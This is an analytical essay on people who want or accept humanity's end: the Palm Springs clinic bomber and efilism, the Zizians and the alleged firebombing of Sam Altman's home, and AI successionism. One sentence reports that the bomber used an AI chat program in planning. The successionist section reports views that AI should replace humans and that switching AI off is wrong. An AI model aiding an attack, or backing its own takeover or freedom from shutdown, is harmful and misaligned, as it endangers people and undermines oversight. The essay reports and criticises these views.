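Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs on 17 May 2025, killing only himself. He wanted all conscious life to end, including his own. Aum Shinrikyo, R.I.S.E. and the CSA, by contrast, all planned to outlive the people they meant to kill, and Islamic State wanted Muslims to live under a caliphate.

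### The bombing and the case

The bomb injured four people, wrecked the clinic and damaged buildings around it. The clinic was closed that Saturday, and no embryos were harmed, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). The FBI called the attack terrorism. One of the injured, Sean Bates, worked at a resort across the street. The Palm Springs Post's *One year after the Palm Springs bombing* (2026) reported that he had since been homeless, gone into debt and been refused benefits. The clinic has begun rebuilding and hopes to be fully open by 2027.

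Much of the public evidence about the planning comes from a federal complaint against Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state. The Department of Justice summarises the complaint in *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors alleged that Park shared Bartkus's beliefs, sent him chemicals for making explosives, stayed with him for two weeks in January and February 2025, and ran experiments with him in a garage during that stay. The two had met in online forums for people who oppose procreation.

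Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing. Polish authorities detained him, and American agents arrested him in New York on 3 June. Prosecutors charged him with giving material support to terrorists, and he was later indicted for malicious destruction of property. He died in a federal detention centre in Los Angeles on 24 June, before he could be tried. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, according to Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* (2025).

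Investigators also said that Bartkus used an AI chat program in planning the attack. He allegedly had Park's help too, and he seems to have experimented with explosives on a YouTube channel, so the case cannot show how much the program added, if anything, to what he could have learned elsewhere.

Bartkus left a website and a half-hour recording. He said he was angry that he existed and that nobody had asked for his consent. A close friend had also died about a month before the attack, and he wrote on the website about losing someone he could relate to. Gizmodo concludes that he was struggling with more than a philosophy, which is surely right. But grief cannot explain everything, because if the complaint is accurate, he was already working on explosives in January, well before his friend died.

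### From "life contains suffering" to "life should end"

Antinatalism is the view that having children is wrong. Its best-known defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar, who published *Better Never to Have Been* in 2006. His most famous argument starts from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. If a couple decide against having a child who would have lived in agony, Benatar counts the absence of that pain as good, even though nobody exists to enjoy it. If they decide against having a child who would have been happy, he thinks nobody is worse off, because there is no child to miss the happiness. On his view, never existing therefore has an advantage and no disadvantage. Since every life contains some pain, he concludes that starting one always does harm.

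The argument is weakest where it treats the two couples differently. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody is there to enjoy it, a critic may ask why the absence of pleasure cannot be bad when nobody is there to miss it. Benatar also argues, independently of the asymmetry, that human lives go much worse than people like to think.

If everyone acted on antinatalism, humanity would die out as the last generation aged. Many antinatalists therefore hold a pro-extinction view, whether or not they dwell on it. But acting on it only means not having children, which doesn't require anyone to die sooner.

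Efilism, whose name is "life" spelled backwards, goes further than antinatalism and holds that all sentient life, human and animal, should cease. The Long Beach Post traces the doctrine to Gary Mosher, a New Jersey man who has promoted it in hundreds of YouTube videos. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) describes it as extending antinatalism from humans to every creature that can feel, but Benatar's antinatalism already covers all sentient beings, so that cannot be the whole difference. Efilists also want existing life to end, not just for no new life to begin. Including animals makes this harder to achieve peacefully. People can in principle be persuaded to stop having children, but animals cannot, so anyone who wants suffering to end everywhere must imagine somebody ending it for the animals.

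Promortalism, roughly the view that it is better to die than to go on living, has no settled definition. Baumgartner treats it as more extreme than efilism and defines it as the belief that sentient beings should die sooner rather than later, voluntarily or not. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, almost reverses the distinction, describing promortalists as accepting or even encouraging suicide but opposing harm to others, and efilists as wanting extermination. Bartkus called himself a promortalist and used "promortalism" and "efilism" interchangeably. In the recording he hoped to rid the planet of "the disease of life", which makes him an efilist in Pozzoli's terms.

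The labels are therefore a poor guide to who is dangerous. A person can believe that suffering outweighs everything good in life, that no one should be born, and even that an empty planet would be an improvement, without being a threat to anyone. They become dangerous when they also decide that it is acceptable to kill people who want to live.

### Why Benatar rejects killing

Benatar responded to the bombing in The Philosophical Salon, an online magazine. He complained that the press had focused on Bartkus's antinatalism when Bartkus's promortalism had far more to do with killing. Benatar himself rejects promortalism.

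One is that death is itself a serious harm, and part of what makes coming into existence bad, since everyone who is born must die, usually with some pain. Benatar thinks that people confuse a life worth starting with a life worth continuing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his position as holding that no lives are worth starting, but many are worth continuing. Similarly, someone might regret enrolling on a course and still have good reason to finish it.

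Benatar's other reason is that killing people violates their right to decide whether their lives are worth continuing. He also respects the choices of parents. He thinks procreation is wrong but should be legal, just as people should be free to say things they ought not to say.

Some philosophers doubt that Benatar can consistently reject promortalism. Sullivan-Bissett argues in *Better to Return Whence We Came* that if Benatar is right about how bad the human predicament is, promortalism follows and most people would be better off dead. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death cannot harm us, because once it comes we are no longer there to be harmed. If Epicurus was right, Benatar loses one of his two reasons for rejecting promortalism.

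These arguments concern whether Benatar is consistent, and a reader who finds the conclusion absurd can take that as a reason to reject his pessimism. They also don't affect the second reason. Even if death were good for somebody, that would not entitle a stranger to kill them, just as a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses. A promortalist can justify murder only by denying that such rights matter. Negative utilitarianism, the theory that the only duty is to minimise suffering, does imply that they don't, at least in its simplest form. Benatar is not a utilitarian of any kind and says that the case for antinatalism does not rely on utilitarianism.

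### How antinatalists and efilists responded

Bartkus had directed readers to Mosher's videos. The day after the bombing, Mosher posted a new video denouncing it, according to The Intercept (2025). The moderators of a vegan antinatalist forum that Bartkus had mentioned called the attack "unjustifiable, incoherent, immoral, and disgusting". Reddit banned its efilism forum, which had more than 10,000 members, for breaking the site's rules against inciting violence.

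People whom a bomber names as an influence have an obvious interest in condemning him. Benatar's condemnation is the most convincing, because he had defended reproductive freedom in his book nineteen years earlier. The efilists' record is mixed. Their Reddit forum had a rule against violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects the moderators were partly trying to avoid a ban. He also reports that several prominent efilists have excused or called for violence, and that pregnant women are frequent targets of such talk.

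Pozzoli knew of no earlier ideological attack linked to efilism. Not all forum members are believers, and some presumably joined to argue, but one bombing from a community of thousands suggests that very few efilists act on the doctrine. Baxter (2025) writes in *Was 'efilism' the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?* that antinatalism has been gaining ground online and growing more radical.

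Palm Springs's police chief, Andy Mills, thought people in Bartkus's chat rooms must have known something and should have come forward. Two recruits to R.I.S.E. did come forward, but they had met the plotters and knew the plan was real. Members of an efilist forum read statements every day about ending all life, and would have had trouble telling which one to report.

### Was Bartkus a nihilist?

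The FBI said Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations". That spring, journalists and researchers had begun to notice a new term in federal cases, "nihilistic violent extremism". The Justice Department defines it as crime in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. The term has been used mainly against 764, an online network whose members coerce children into harming themselves. Baumgartner reports more than 250 FBI cases related to 764. An offshoot of the network, No Lives Matter, says it wants total annihilation, with no new society to follow.

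Bartkus also wanted annihilation, but he wanted it to prevent suffering, which he thought was so bad that preventing it justified a bombing. Nihilism about values, by contrast, is the belief that nothing is good or bad, and in posts that investigators attribute to him, Bartkus called nihilists "sociopathic." Three analyses that disagree about much else agree that his views were not nihilistic in this sense. Benatar writes that Bartkus had values, many of them the wrong ones. Baumgartner groups the bombing with nihilistic attacks but concedes that efilism is not a nihilistic doctrine. Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, by researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, argues that the FBI misapplied the label.

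The institute's researchers also think the official definition is both too narrow and too broad. It requires a political, social or religious goal, but many of these attackers want only notoriety or the approval of an online group. It also covers almost any extremist who hates society and wants it to collapse. Aum Shinrikyo would arguably qualify, although Asahara's teaching was not nihilistic.

"Nihilistic ideation" is even vaguer. One definition covers violence, despair, loneliness and an "end-of-the-world" philosophy. Riess's CNN report *What is nihilism?* attributes this wording to the FBI, but FEDagent's *FBI* attributes it to Mary Ellen O'Toole, a retired FBI profiler. A definition that groups loneliness with apocalyptic belief is little help to an investigator trying to establish motive.

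Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* calls the category a valuable step forward in counterterrorism. But the article opens with a teenager accused of murdering his parents to finance an assassination and "save the white race", which is clearly an ideological aim.

A better argument for grouping Bartkus with these attackers is that he behaved like them. He tried to livestream the bombing, wrote a website in a question-and-answer format that Pozzoli traces to an earlier mass killer, and claimed the Sandy Hook school shooter as a forerunner. He said he wanted "to get people's attention". The institute linked eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024 to nihilistic subcultures, and counted twice as many deaths from them as from ideological attacks. Police trying to prevent the next attack may reasonably care more about such behavior than about the attacker's philosophy.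 But for understanding who would want to kill all of humanity, it matters that Bartkus thought he was doing good.

### Is this apocalyptic belief?

Efilists object to life continuing but do not predict that the world will soon end, so efilism is not an apocalyptic belief. It is not a form of millennialism either, because nobody would be left to enjoy the peace that followed extinction. It also differs from the hope that AI will continue in humanity's place, since conscious machines could suffer as well.

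Efilism shares some features with the beliefs of violent apocalyptic groups. Pozzoli notes that Bartkus presented it as a truth open only to a few, which "the system" was trying to hide. The closest parallel is with Aum's doctrine of *poa*. Asahara taught that killing people could spare them aeons in hell, and an efilist can argue that it spares them the suffering still to come in this life. A killer who accepts either argument can think of murder as a kindness, though Asahara's depended on rebirth and the efilist's assumes that nothing follows death.

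Efilism has no prophecy, so its followers cannot be embarrassed when a predicted date passes, as Dorothy Martin and Leland Jensen were. They also have no god to wait for, so an efilist who wants the end must hope that humans will cause it. This seems to lead most of them to gloom and online argument, but it gives someone inclined to act one less reason to wait.

Threats are also less likely to work on someone like Bartkus. The CSA surrendered because its members wanted to live, but Bartkus did not want to live. He comes closer than any of Torres's examples to a person who would press the doomsday button, because he valued neither his own survival nor anyone else's and said so. He might still have responded to help.

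His attack was much more limited than what he said he wanted. He bombed the clinic while it was closed, and he chose it as a symbol of procreation. That target suits an opponent of birth better than an advocate of universal death. But it is unclear whether he picked a day when the staff would be away, and he plainly accepted the risk to passers-by.

The bombing also worked against the goal of reducing suffering. It could not noticeably change the number of births, it hurt four people, and it made the doctrine more hated. Even an efilist could accept the forum moderators' valid objection that it was incoherent. But that objection applies only to small attacks. An efilist who accepted it could still favour an attack that killed everyone quickly, and only a belief in other people's rights or the lack of any means to carry it out would stop them.

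## Violence by people who feared AI: the Zizians and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Bartkus wanted humanity to die out. The Zizians, a small group that began in California, and Daniel Moreno-Gama, a young Texan accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive, are instead associated with the fear that AI will kill everyone. This belief is usually avertive, meaning that people who hold it hope to prevent the disaster. Nobody has accused the Zizians or Moreno-Gama of using AI to cause mass death. Their cases are relevant because they involve people who believed in an AI apocalypse and then allegedly turned to violence.

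### How the Zizians formed

The group takes its name from Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, whom authorities describe as its leader. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

The group's members came out of the rationalist community, a network of people, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, who try to reason more accurately and who worried about AI long before the problem was widely known. LaSota moved to the area in about 2016, partly because she was worried about AI, and attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in Berkeley. She later fell out with the organisation, and in November 2019 police arrested her and three others for blocking the entrance to one of its retreats, where they had come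 in robes and masks to accuse it of misconduct.

LaSota set out her ideas on a blog called *Sinceriously*. She regarded killing animals for food as an atrocity on a vast scale, and thought that the two hemispheres of a person's brain could have different values and different genders. She also drew on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Yudkowsky had proposed that an agent should choose as if it were choosing for every copy of its reasoning, including the copy in the mind of anyone trying to predict it. Blackmailers would leave such an agent alone if they could foresee that it would never pay. LaSota adapted this argument into a rule for living, that one should never give in to coercion, whatever the consequences.

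The rule protects people only if their opponents know about the commitment beforehand and believe it. A landlord seeking unpaid rent cannot read his tenants' minds, and asking for rent is not blackmail. If the threat of resistance deters nobody, a person who follows the rule ends up in a fight.

The people around LaSota were young and well educated. Michelle Zajko had two degrees and had held research internships at children's hospitals before online chatrooms drew her in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *From NASA intern to national fugitive* (2025). Maximilian Snyder and Teresa Youngblut had attended the same private school in Seattle, and in 2023 Snyder won $11,000 in an AI research competition. Open Vallejo (2025), a local news site, described the two as a couple who appeared to sympathise with the group, which is a looser tie than membership. Aum also attracted science graduates,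 but it was far larger and richer than the Zizians, several of whom lived in converted box trucks on rented land.

### Six deaths and the court cases

Authorities have linked the Zizians to six deaths between November 2022 and January 2025, including those of two members or associates of the group.

The first death followed a dispute over rented land. Curtis Lind owned the lot in Vallejo, California, where some of the group kept their trucks. Prosecutors say that Suri Dao, Alexander Leatham and Emma Borhanian attacked him in November 2022 when they faced eviction. Courthouse News reported that Lind's skull was shattered and a sword went through his torso, but he shot Borhanian dead and wounded Leatham. Dao and Leatham are charged with murder and attempted murder. Their trial was due to begin in March 2026.

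Zajko's parents, Richard and Rita, were both shot in the head at their home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve that year, their daughter's thirtieth birthday. A few hours earlier, Rita had texted her daughter that she was sorry about their rift. In June 2026, prosecutors charged Zajko with both murders. Tanner Rouse, the district attorney, said that she had been in the house and had arranged the killings, whether or not she fired the gun, but he admitted that "we don't have a smoking gun", as VTDigger (2026) reported. He did not know who had helped her. Zajko denies any part in the deaths and has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself.

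Lind was going to testify against Dao and Leatham, but he was killed on 17 January 2025, at age 82. Prosecutors allege that Snyder killed him to keep him from testifying, according to Hopkins, who covered the case for Open Vallejo. Snyder pleaded not guilty that March and could face the death penalty.

Three days after Lind's death, David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, stopped a car that Youngblut was driving in northern Vermont. Maland and Youngblut's companion, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in the gunfight that followed. Federal prosecutors charged Youngblut with murder and gave notice that they would seek the death penalty. Youngblut pleaded not guilty in September 2025 (VTDigger, 2025). In a filing, the defence has since questioned whether the officers' accounts of the shooting are accurate and candid (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). On 28 September 2026, the court held its first hearing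 in the case in over a year (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Judge Christina Reiss told the lawyers that she would now supervise the sharing of evidence, and set another hearing for 23 November.

Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third associate, Daniel Blank, in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner complained about strangers parked on his property. All three face state charges of trespassing and illegally possessing guns and drugs. Zajko also faces a federal charge in Vermont of lying to buy firearms, one of which prosecutors say was used to kill Maland. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive, but she is not charged with killing anyone. A judge ordered an evaluation of her mental competence in the federal case. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November 2026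 that she would act as her own lawyer.

### Whether fear of AI led to the killings

The motives prosecutors have offered have little to do with AI. They say the first attack on Lind arose from an eviction, and that he was later killed to silence him as a witness. Rouse said it was hard to tell what had led to the Zajko murders, and nobody has publicly explained what Youngblut was doing in Vermont. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that prosecutors have accused the group of using violence when its worldview is challenged. This is the closest they have come to alleging an ideological motive, but it is broad, since that worldview includes veganism and ideas about gender as well as AI.

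The dead in the Zizian case were a landlord, a couple in a Philadelphia suburb, a border agent and two of the group's own circle. Killing them could not have slowed the development of AI, and nobody has shown that the killers thought it would. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) still presents the Zizians as an example of violence against technology. Abrams, a researcher on extremism at George Washington University, writes that LaSota drifted toward the belief that AI threatens humanity and embraced violence to stop it. But LaSota was already worried about AI before she broke with the rationalists, as were thousands of people who never hurt anyone.

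Fear of AI may have mattered less directly. It helped to bring these people together, and someone who believes that the fate of the world depends on a few clear thinkers may come to see police, landlords and parents as obstacles. This is plausible, but the group's beliefs about animals could have had the same effects. If the prosecutors are right about Snyder, Lind's murder most resembles Aum's killing of the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto, who was also about to cause his killers' group serious legal trouble. In both cases an earlier crime or deception gave members something to protect.

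### The attack on Altman's home

The case against Moreno-Gama is much more closely connected to AI. Prosecutors say the 20-year-old threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco in the early hours of 10 April 2026. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside.

The federal complaint alleges that he was carrying kerosene and a document that listed the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The document also described how AI would destroy humanity. Investigators found earlier online writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. He had said much the same when reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* interviewed him before the attack.

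Moreno-Gama faces federal and state charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and Moreno-Gama's lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of a trial, but his lawyers were not asking for it then, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

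Abrams wrote two days before that hearing that his belief about extinction led him to attack. The alleged document makes this likely, at least as an explanation for his choice of target. Psychosis might explain why he acted when so many people with the same belief do not. The two explanations are compatible, because people losing touch with reality often build delusions from things they have read or heard.

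What he had read and heard was widely known. Dorothy Martin's followers had only her word that a flood was coming, but someone who fears extinction by AI can cite well-known scientists and the heads of the companies building it. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and Altman told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world. A person can therefore arrive at the belief alone, without a prophet or closed community. This also makes the belief a poor warning sign of violence, since a great many peaceful people say what he told reporters in the podcast interview.

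### "If everyone will die, anything is permitted"

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can argue for violence in a few steps. About eight billion people are alive, so an attack with even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing their deaths would save 8,000 lives on average. By this reasoning, an attack that killed ten people would seem justified, and refusing to carry it out would seem squeamish.

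The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the attack can only help. If the attack also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, the expected benefit is zero, and the attack still kills ten people. Nobody can estimate such tiny chances well enough to know which is larger.

The harm would probably be larger. OpenAI would replace a murdered chief executive, and its competitors would keep working in the meantime. Companies under attack would probably become more secretive, making dangerous work harder for outsiders to notice. Politicians might associate calls for regulation with arson. Employees who worry about safety might find it harder to speak up if their colleagues connected that worry with the man who had threatened to burn them alive.

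A believer could answer that this only rules out ineffective attacks. That is partly true, and the argument that Bartkus's bombing was incoherent had the same weakness. But the believer might also be wrong about the danger. Leland Jensen and his deputy named twenty dates for disaster and were wrong every time. If being convinced of a coming catastrophe were enough to justify killing, Jensen's followers would be as justified as anyone else, and so would someone who thought that delaying AI would kill millions by delaying cures. People who disagreed about the future would be entitled to kill each other. A rule against private violence has to apply to people who feel certain, because they are the most tempted to break it.

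The victims also have rights. Most people accept force in self-defence only when a threat is imminent, nothing milder would work and the force has a real chance of stopping the threat. Burning down an executive's house meets none of these conditions. People who fear AI can lobby, publish, protest, do safety research or refuse to work for AI companies. These methods may be too slow, but that does not make an attack effective.

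Unlike Bartkus or Aum, an avertive believer wants to keep people alive. Such a person has reason to attack a few executives or buildings, but little reason to want mass death. The exception would be someone who decided that wrecking industrial civilisation was the only way to stop AI, and that a billion deaths were better than eight billion. No one in these cases has been accused of planning anything on that scale, but this form of the argument would matter most for catastrophic misuse.

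### What people who warn about AI have said about violence

The people who have warned longest about extinction from AI generally reject private violence. Yudkowsky is the least clear example, because in a 2023 *Time* article he called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said that states should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. Some readers took this as encouragement to attack AI companies. Yudkowsky has replied that he meant governments enforcing an agreement, and that attacks by individuals would be wrong and would not stop AI.

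The distinction is reasonable. Unlike a man with a petrol bomb, governments could in principle agree to a treaty covering every company in every major country, and they answer, however imperfectly, for the force they use. Still, an article that discusses air strikes implies that stopping AI might be worth killing for, and a disturbed reader might remember that better than the treaty.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, also requires its protests to be peaceful. Rationalists warned one another about LaSota's circle well before it became national news. In February 2023, three months after the sword attack, a member published *A community alert about Ziz* on LessWrong, which advised readers to be careful around the group. Organisations have a strong reason to condemn attacks that hurt their cause, so their statements are better evidence of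 sincerity if they came before the violence that made them convenient, as PauseAI's policy and the LessWrong alert did.

### The dispute over apocalyptic language

Abrams accepts that AI companies should be open about the risks but argues that "doomerism" from their leaders frightens the public and may be making violence more likely. The argument rests partly on the claim that people who expect the world to end tolerate more risk and become more willing to take extreme action. The survey by Billet and colleagues gives this claim only limited support, because it did not measure violence and the people who tolerated more risk were those who expected the end to be good, unlike someone terrified of extinction.

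Abrams also points to Islamic State, whose apocalyptic propaganda gave its followers a sense of urgency. The comparison leaves out that Islamic State told its followers whom to kill and praised them for doing it, while AI researchers who warn of extinction usually ask for laws.

In *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, Mauro Lubrano separates three kinds of grievance. Some people object to what technology does to their jobs and incomes, some to a loss of meaning and control over their own lives, and some to a threat to humanity or nature as a whole. Counterterrorism research that extended his framework to AI in 2026 argues that AI could provoke violence through all three, including by people who belong to no extremist movement. For example, four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who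 had supported a data centre. The shooter left a note that read "No Data Centers", which does not suggest a fear of extinction.

The same research proposes that AI creates an "accountability gap". When an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, no single official has made the decision, so an angry claimant may turn on whatever person or building seems to represent the system. This idea is useful for cases of lost jobs and benefits but helps less with Moreno-Gama, because a person who fears extinction can easily find somebody to hold responsible. The heads of the leading companies are famous, and several of them have described the danger in public.

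The framework is theoretical, and its proponents do not claim to predict how much violence there will be. But they do warn against treating scepticism about AI as a sign of extremism. Many of the grievances are legitimate, and in the past comparable grievances have tended to lead to violence when people felt a real harm and saw no lawful way to address it. Surveillance of peaceful critics would confirm that lawful protest was useless, and so might increase the violence it was meant to prevent.

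People who sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone have a strong reply to Abrams. If they are right, keeping quiet would lower the risk that one listener in many millions becomes violent, but it would deprive the public of the information it most needs. Doctors warn the public about an epidemic even if a frightened person might attack a laboratory. Abrams asks for a narrative "based on facts and not fear", but that does not help when people disagree about the facts. Someone who has examined the evidence and concluded that extinction is likely cannot make that conclusion less frightening without making it less accurate.

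The reply justifies warning people, but not every way of doing it. A speaker can say how uncertain the estimate is, avoid calling particular people murderers of the human race, and explain what a worried listener could usefully do. Explaining what to do may matter most if hopelessness helps turn grievance into violence.

Abrams's best point is about the AI companies, whose leaders warn that AI could be disastrous and then, under pressure from competitors, keep building it as fast as they can. A campaigner who says that everyone may die is at least asking for action, but when an executive says it and keeps building, listeners may conclude that warnings have no effect, and softer language from the executive would not change that.

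## The view that AI should replace humanity

Daniel Moreno-Gama expected AI to cause human extinction and wanted to stop it. Successionists, by contrast, think that AI should replace humanity, or may rightly do so, and some would accept human extinction as part of that change. Unlike efilists, who want all conscious life to end, successionists hope that better minds will follow. Several prominent technologists have expressed views close to successionism, some publicly and some at private events.

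### The Worthy Successor symposium

In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. He had already held one in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself".

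The fullest account of the New York meeting is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel. Faggella told the audience that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, by which he meant the ability to have experiences and to matter morally. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch carrying it. He thought humans should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine. He saw no reason to tie all moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes". The audience applauded loudly.

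Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, dissented, saying AI could simply be a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella called him brave for coming and said that in almost any other room in the country most people would have agreed with him.

The others also disagreed among themselves. Some were transhumanists, who want people to use technology to improve their bodies and minds and perhaps eventually move their minds into computers. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, though only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company went further and said it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learned from human writing. This is a weak consolation, because libraries also preserve human writing and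 nobody thinks that makes up for the death of their readers.

To attend, Samuel had to agree not to name anyone except the keynote speakers, so outsiders cannot check who said these things or how senior they were.

### From Moravec to Sutton

The idea is much older than the current AI boom. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he did not think this was a tragedy. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, asked in a 1994 *Scientific American* article whether robots would inherit the Earth and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." Both men expected people to move their minds into machines or replace parts of their brains, so neither sharply distinguished humans changing from humans disappearing.

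Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly defended this view at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's written recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page accused Musk of "speciesism", philosophers' term for prejudice in favour of one's own species.

Musk opposed Page then but has since written something similar. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity. The metaphor suggests this, but Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans,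 and he has also promoted brain implants as a way for people to keep up with AI.

The most eminent current defender is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. He argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He gave four steps:

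- No government or organisation can make all of humanity act on one plan.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

None of the steps is certain. Countries have held back from cloning human beings for decades without a world government, so some technologies can be restrained without a single plan. The most intelligent people seldom rule their countries, although an AI's advantage could be far larger than any gap between people. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that AI will become powerful, and humans could survive under it.

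Sutton also thinks people should welcome the change. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) writes that one can see AI as the universe's next big step, an inevitable one that people should embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But something can be inevitable without being good, as with the Sun's eventual destruction of life on Earth.

His other argument is moral. In remarks to The Wall Street Journal quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that this outcome would be acceptable if humans really were holding the universe back. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future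 of AI alignment?*, he has also said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people might in some contexts regard AI as citizens. He exempted systems such as self-driving cars.

Comparing AI to humanity's children supports treating a conscious AI decently, but it does not support human extinction. Parents who accept that their children will outlive them have not agreed to let their children kill them.

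### The argument and the objections

Few successionists argue formally, but most of what they say fits an argument with four steps. The first is that value lies in minds of a certain kind and not in a species. The second is that AI could have more of what makes minds valuable. The third is that whatever has more value should take precedence. The fourth is the conclusion that it would be good for AI to replace humanity.

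The opening premise is the most plausible. It would be wrong to torture intelligent aliens for fun if they could love, grieve and suffer, even though they lack human DNA. Samuel objects that nothing is valuable from a cosmic point of view, because value is "always value to someone". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the universe itself would prefer AI, but it works less well against Faggella's version, since a conscious AI would also be someone, and its life could matter to it.

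The next premise depends on whether AI can be conscious, which nobody knows and no agreed test can settle. What a chatbot says about its feelings is poor evidence, because it learned to write from people who described theirs and might produce the same sentences without feeling anything. An AI could also be far better than humans at science and engineering without having any experiences. If machines like that replaced humanity, Faggella's flame would go out, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. This should trouble successionists most, since they care most about how much consciousness the future contains. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI is conscious has a strong reason to wait, because a century's delay is a small loss compared with a one-in-ten chance of losing everything.

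*Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that some of the worry about AI replacing humanity would remain even if AIs were provably conscious, existed as individuals and cared about art and philosophy. One remaining problem is the premise that beings with more value take precedence, which confuses having more value with having a stronger claim. A cheerful, brilliant person may get more out of life than a gloomy, dull one, but that does not weaken the gloomy person's right to their house, let alone their life. David Benatar rejected murder partly for this reason.

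Humans may also be entitled to prefer their own kind. Successionists compare this preference to racism, as Page did when he called Musk a speciesist. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that humans have no cosmic standpoint from which to rank themselves, and that in a conflict with superior aliens, the fair question to ask a human who sided with the aliens would be which side they were on. A preference for humans would justify refusing to die for conscious machines but not being cruel to them, just as parents may feed their own children first but may not starve the neighbours' children for amusement.

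The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true, because AI can exist in large numbers without humans disappearing. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so successionists who imagine minds spreading among the stars could leave humanity the whole planet with a negligible loss of total value. Anyone who thinks human lives have some value should then prefer a future with both AI and humans. A successionist can get from "AI should flourish" to "humans should go" only by adding that humans would be in the way or would be better off gone, and the argument about value establishes neither claim.

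Finally, the people affected have not agreed to be replaced. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 American adults, in which 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. These questions were about futures in which humans survive. Support for a future without humans is presumably even lower, as the surveys by Coleman and colleagues suggest. People keep their right to live even when they are wrong about a moral question, so it is not enough for a successionist to answer that the public has also been wrong about others, such as slavery.

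### Torres on other routes to extinction

People other than successionists might also accept the end of the human species. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that journalists who write only about successionism miss a larger group in Silicon Valley. Successionists want to build independent AIs that displace humans. Torres argues that the larger group wants an obedient superintelligence that would help people like themselves become digital beings, and that many in this group strongly object to being displaced by a machine.

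Torres also distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which ordinary humans live on beside their digital descendants, from a "replacement view", on which they do not. Torres thinks that even if the two coexisted at first, ordinary humans would soon die out, because they would use up resources and be useless to the new beings.

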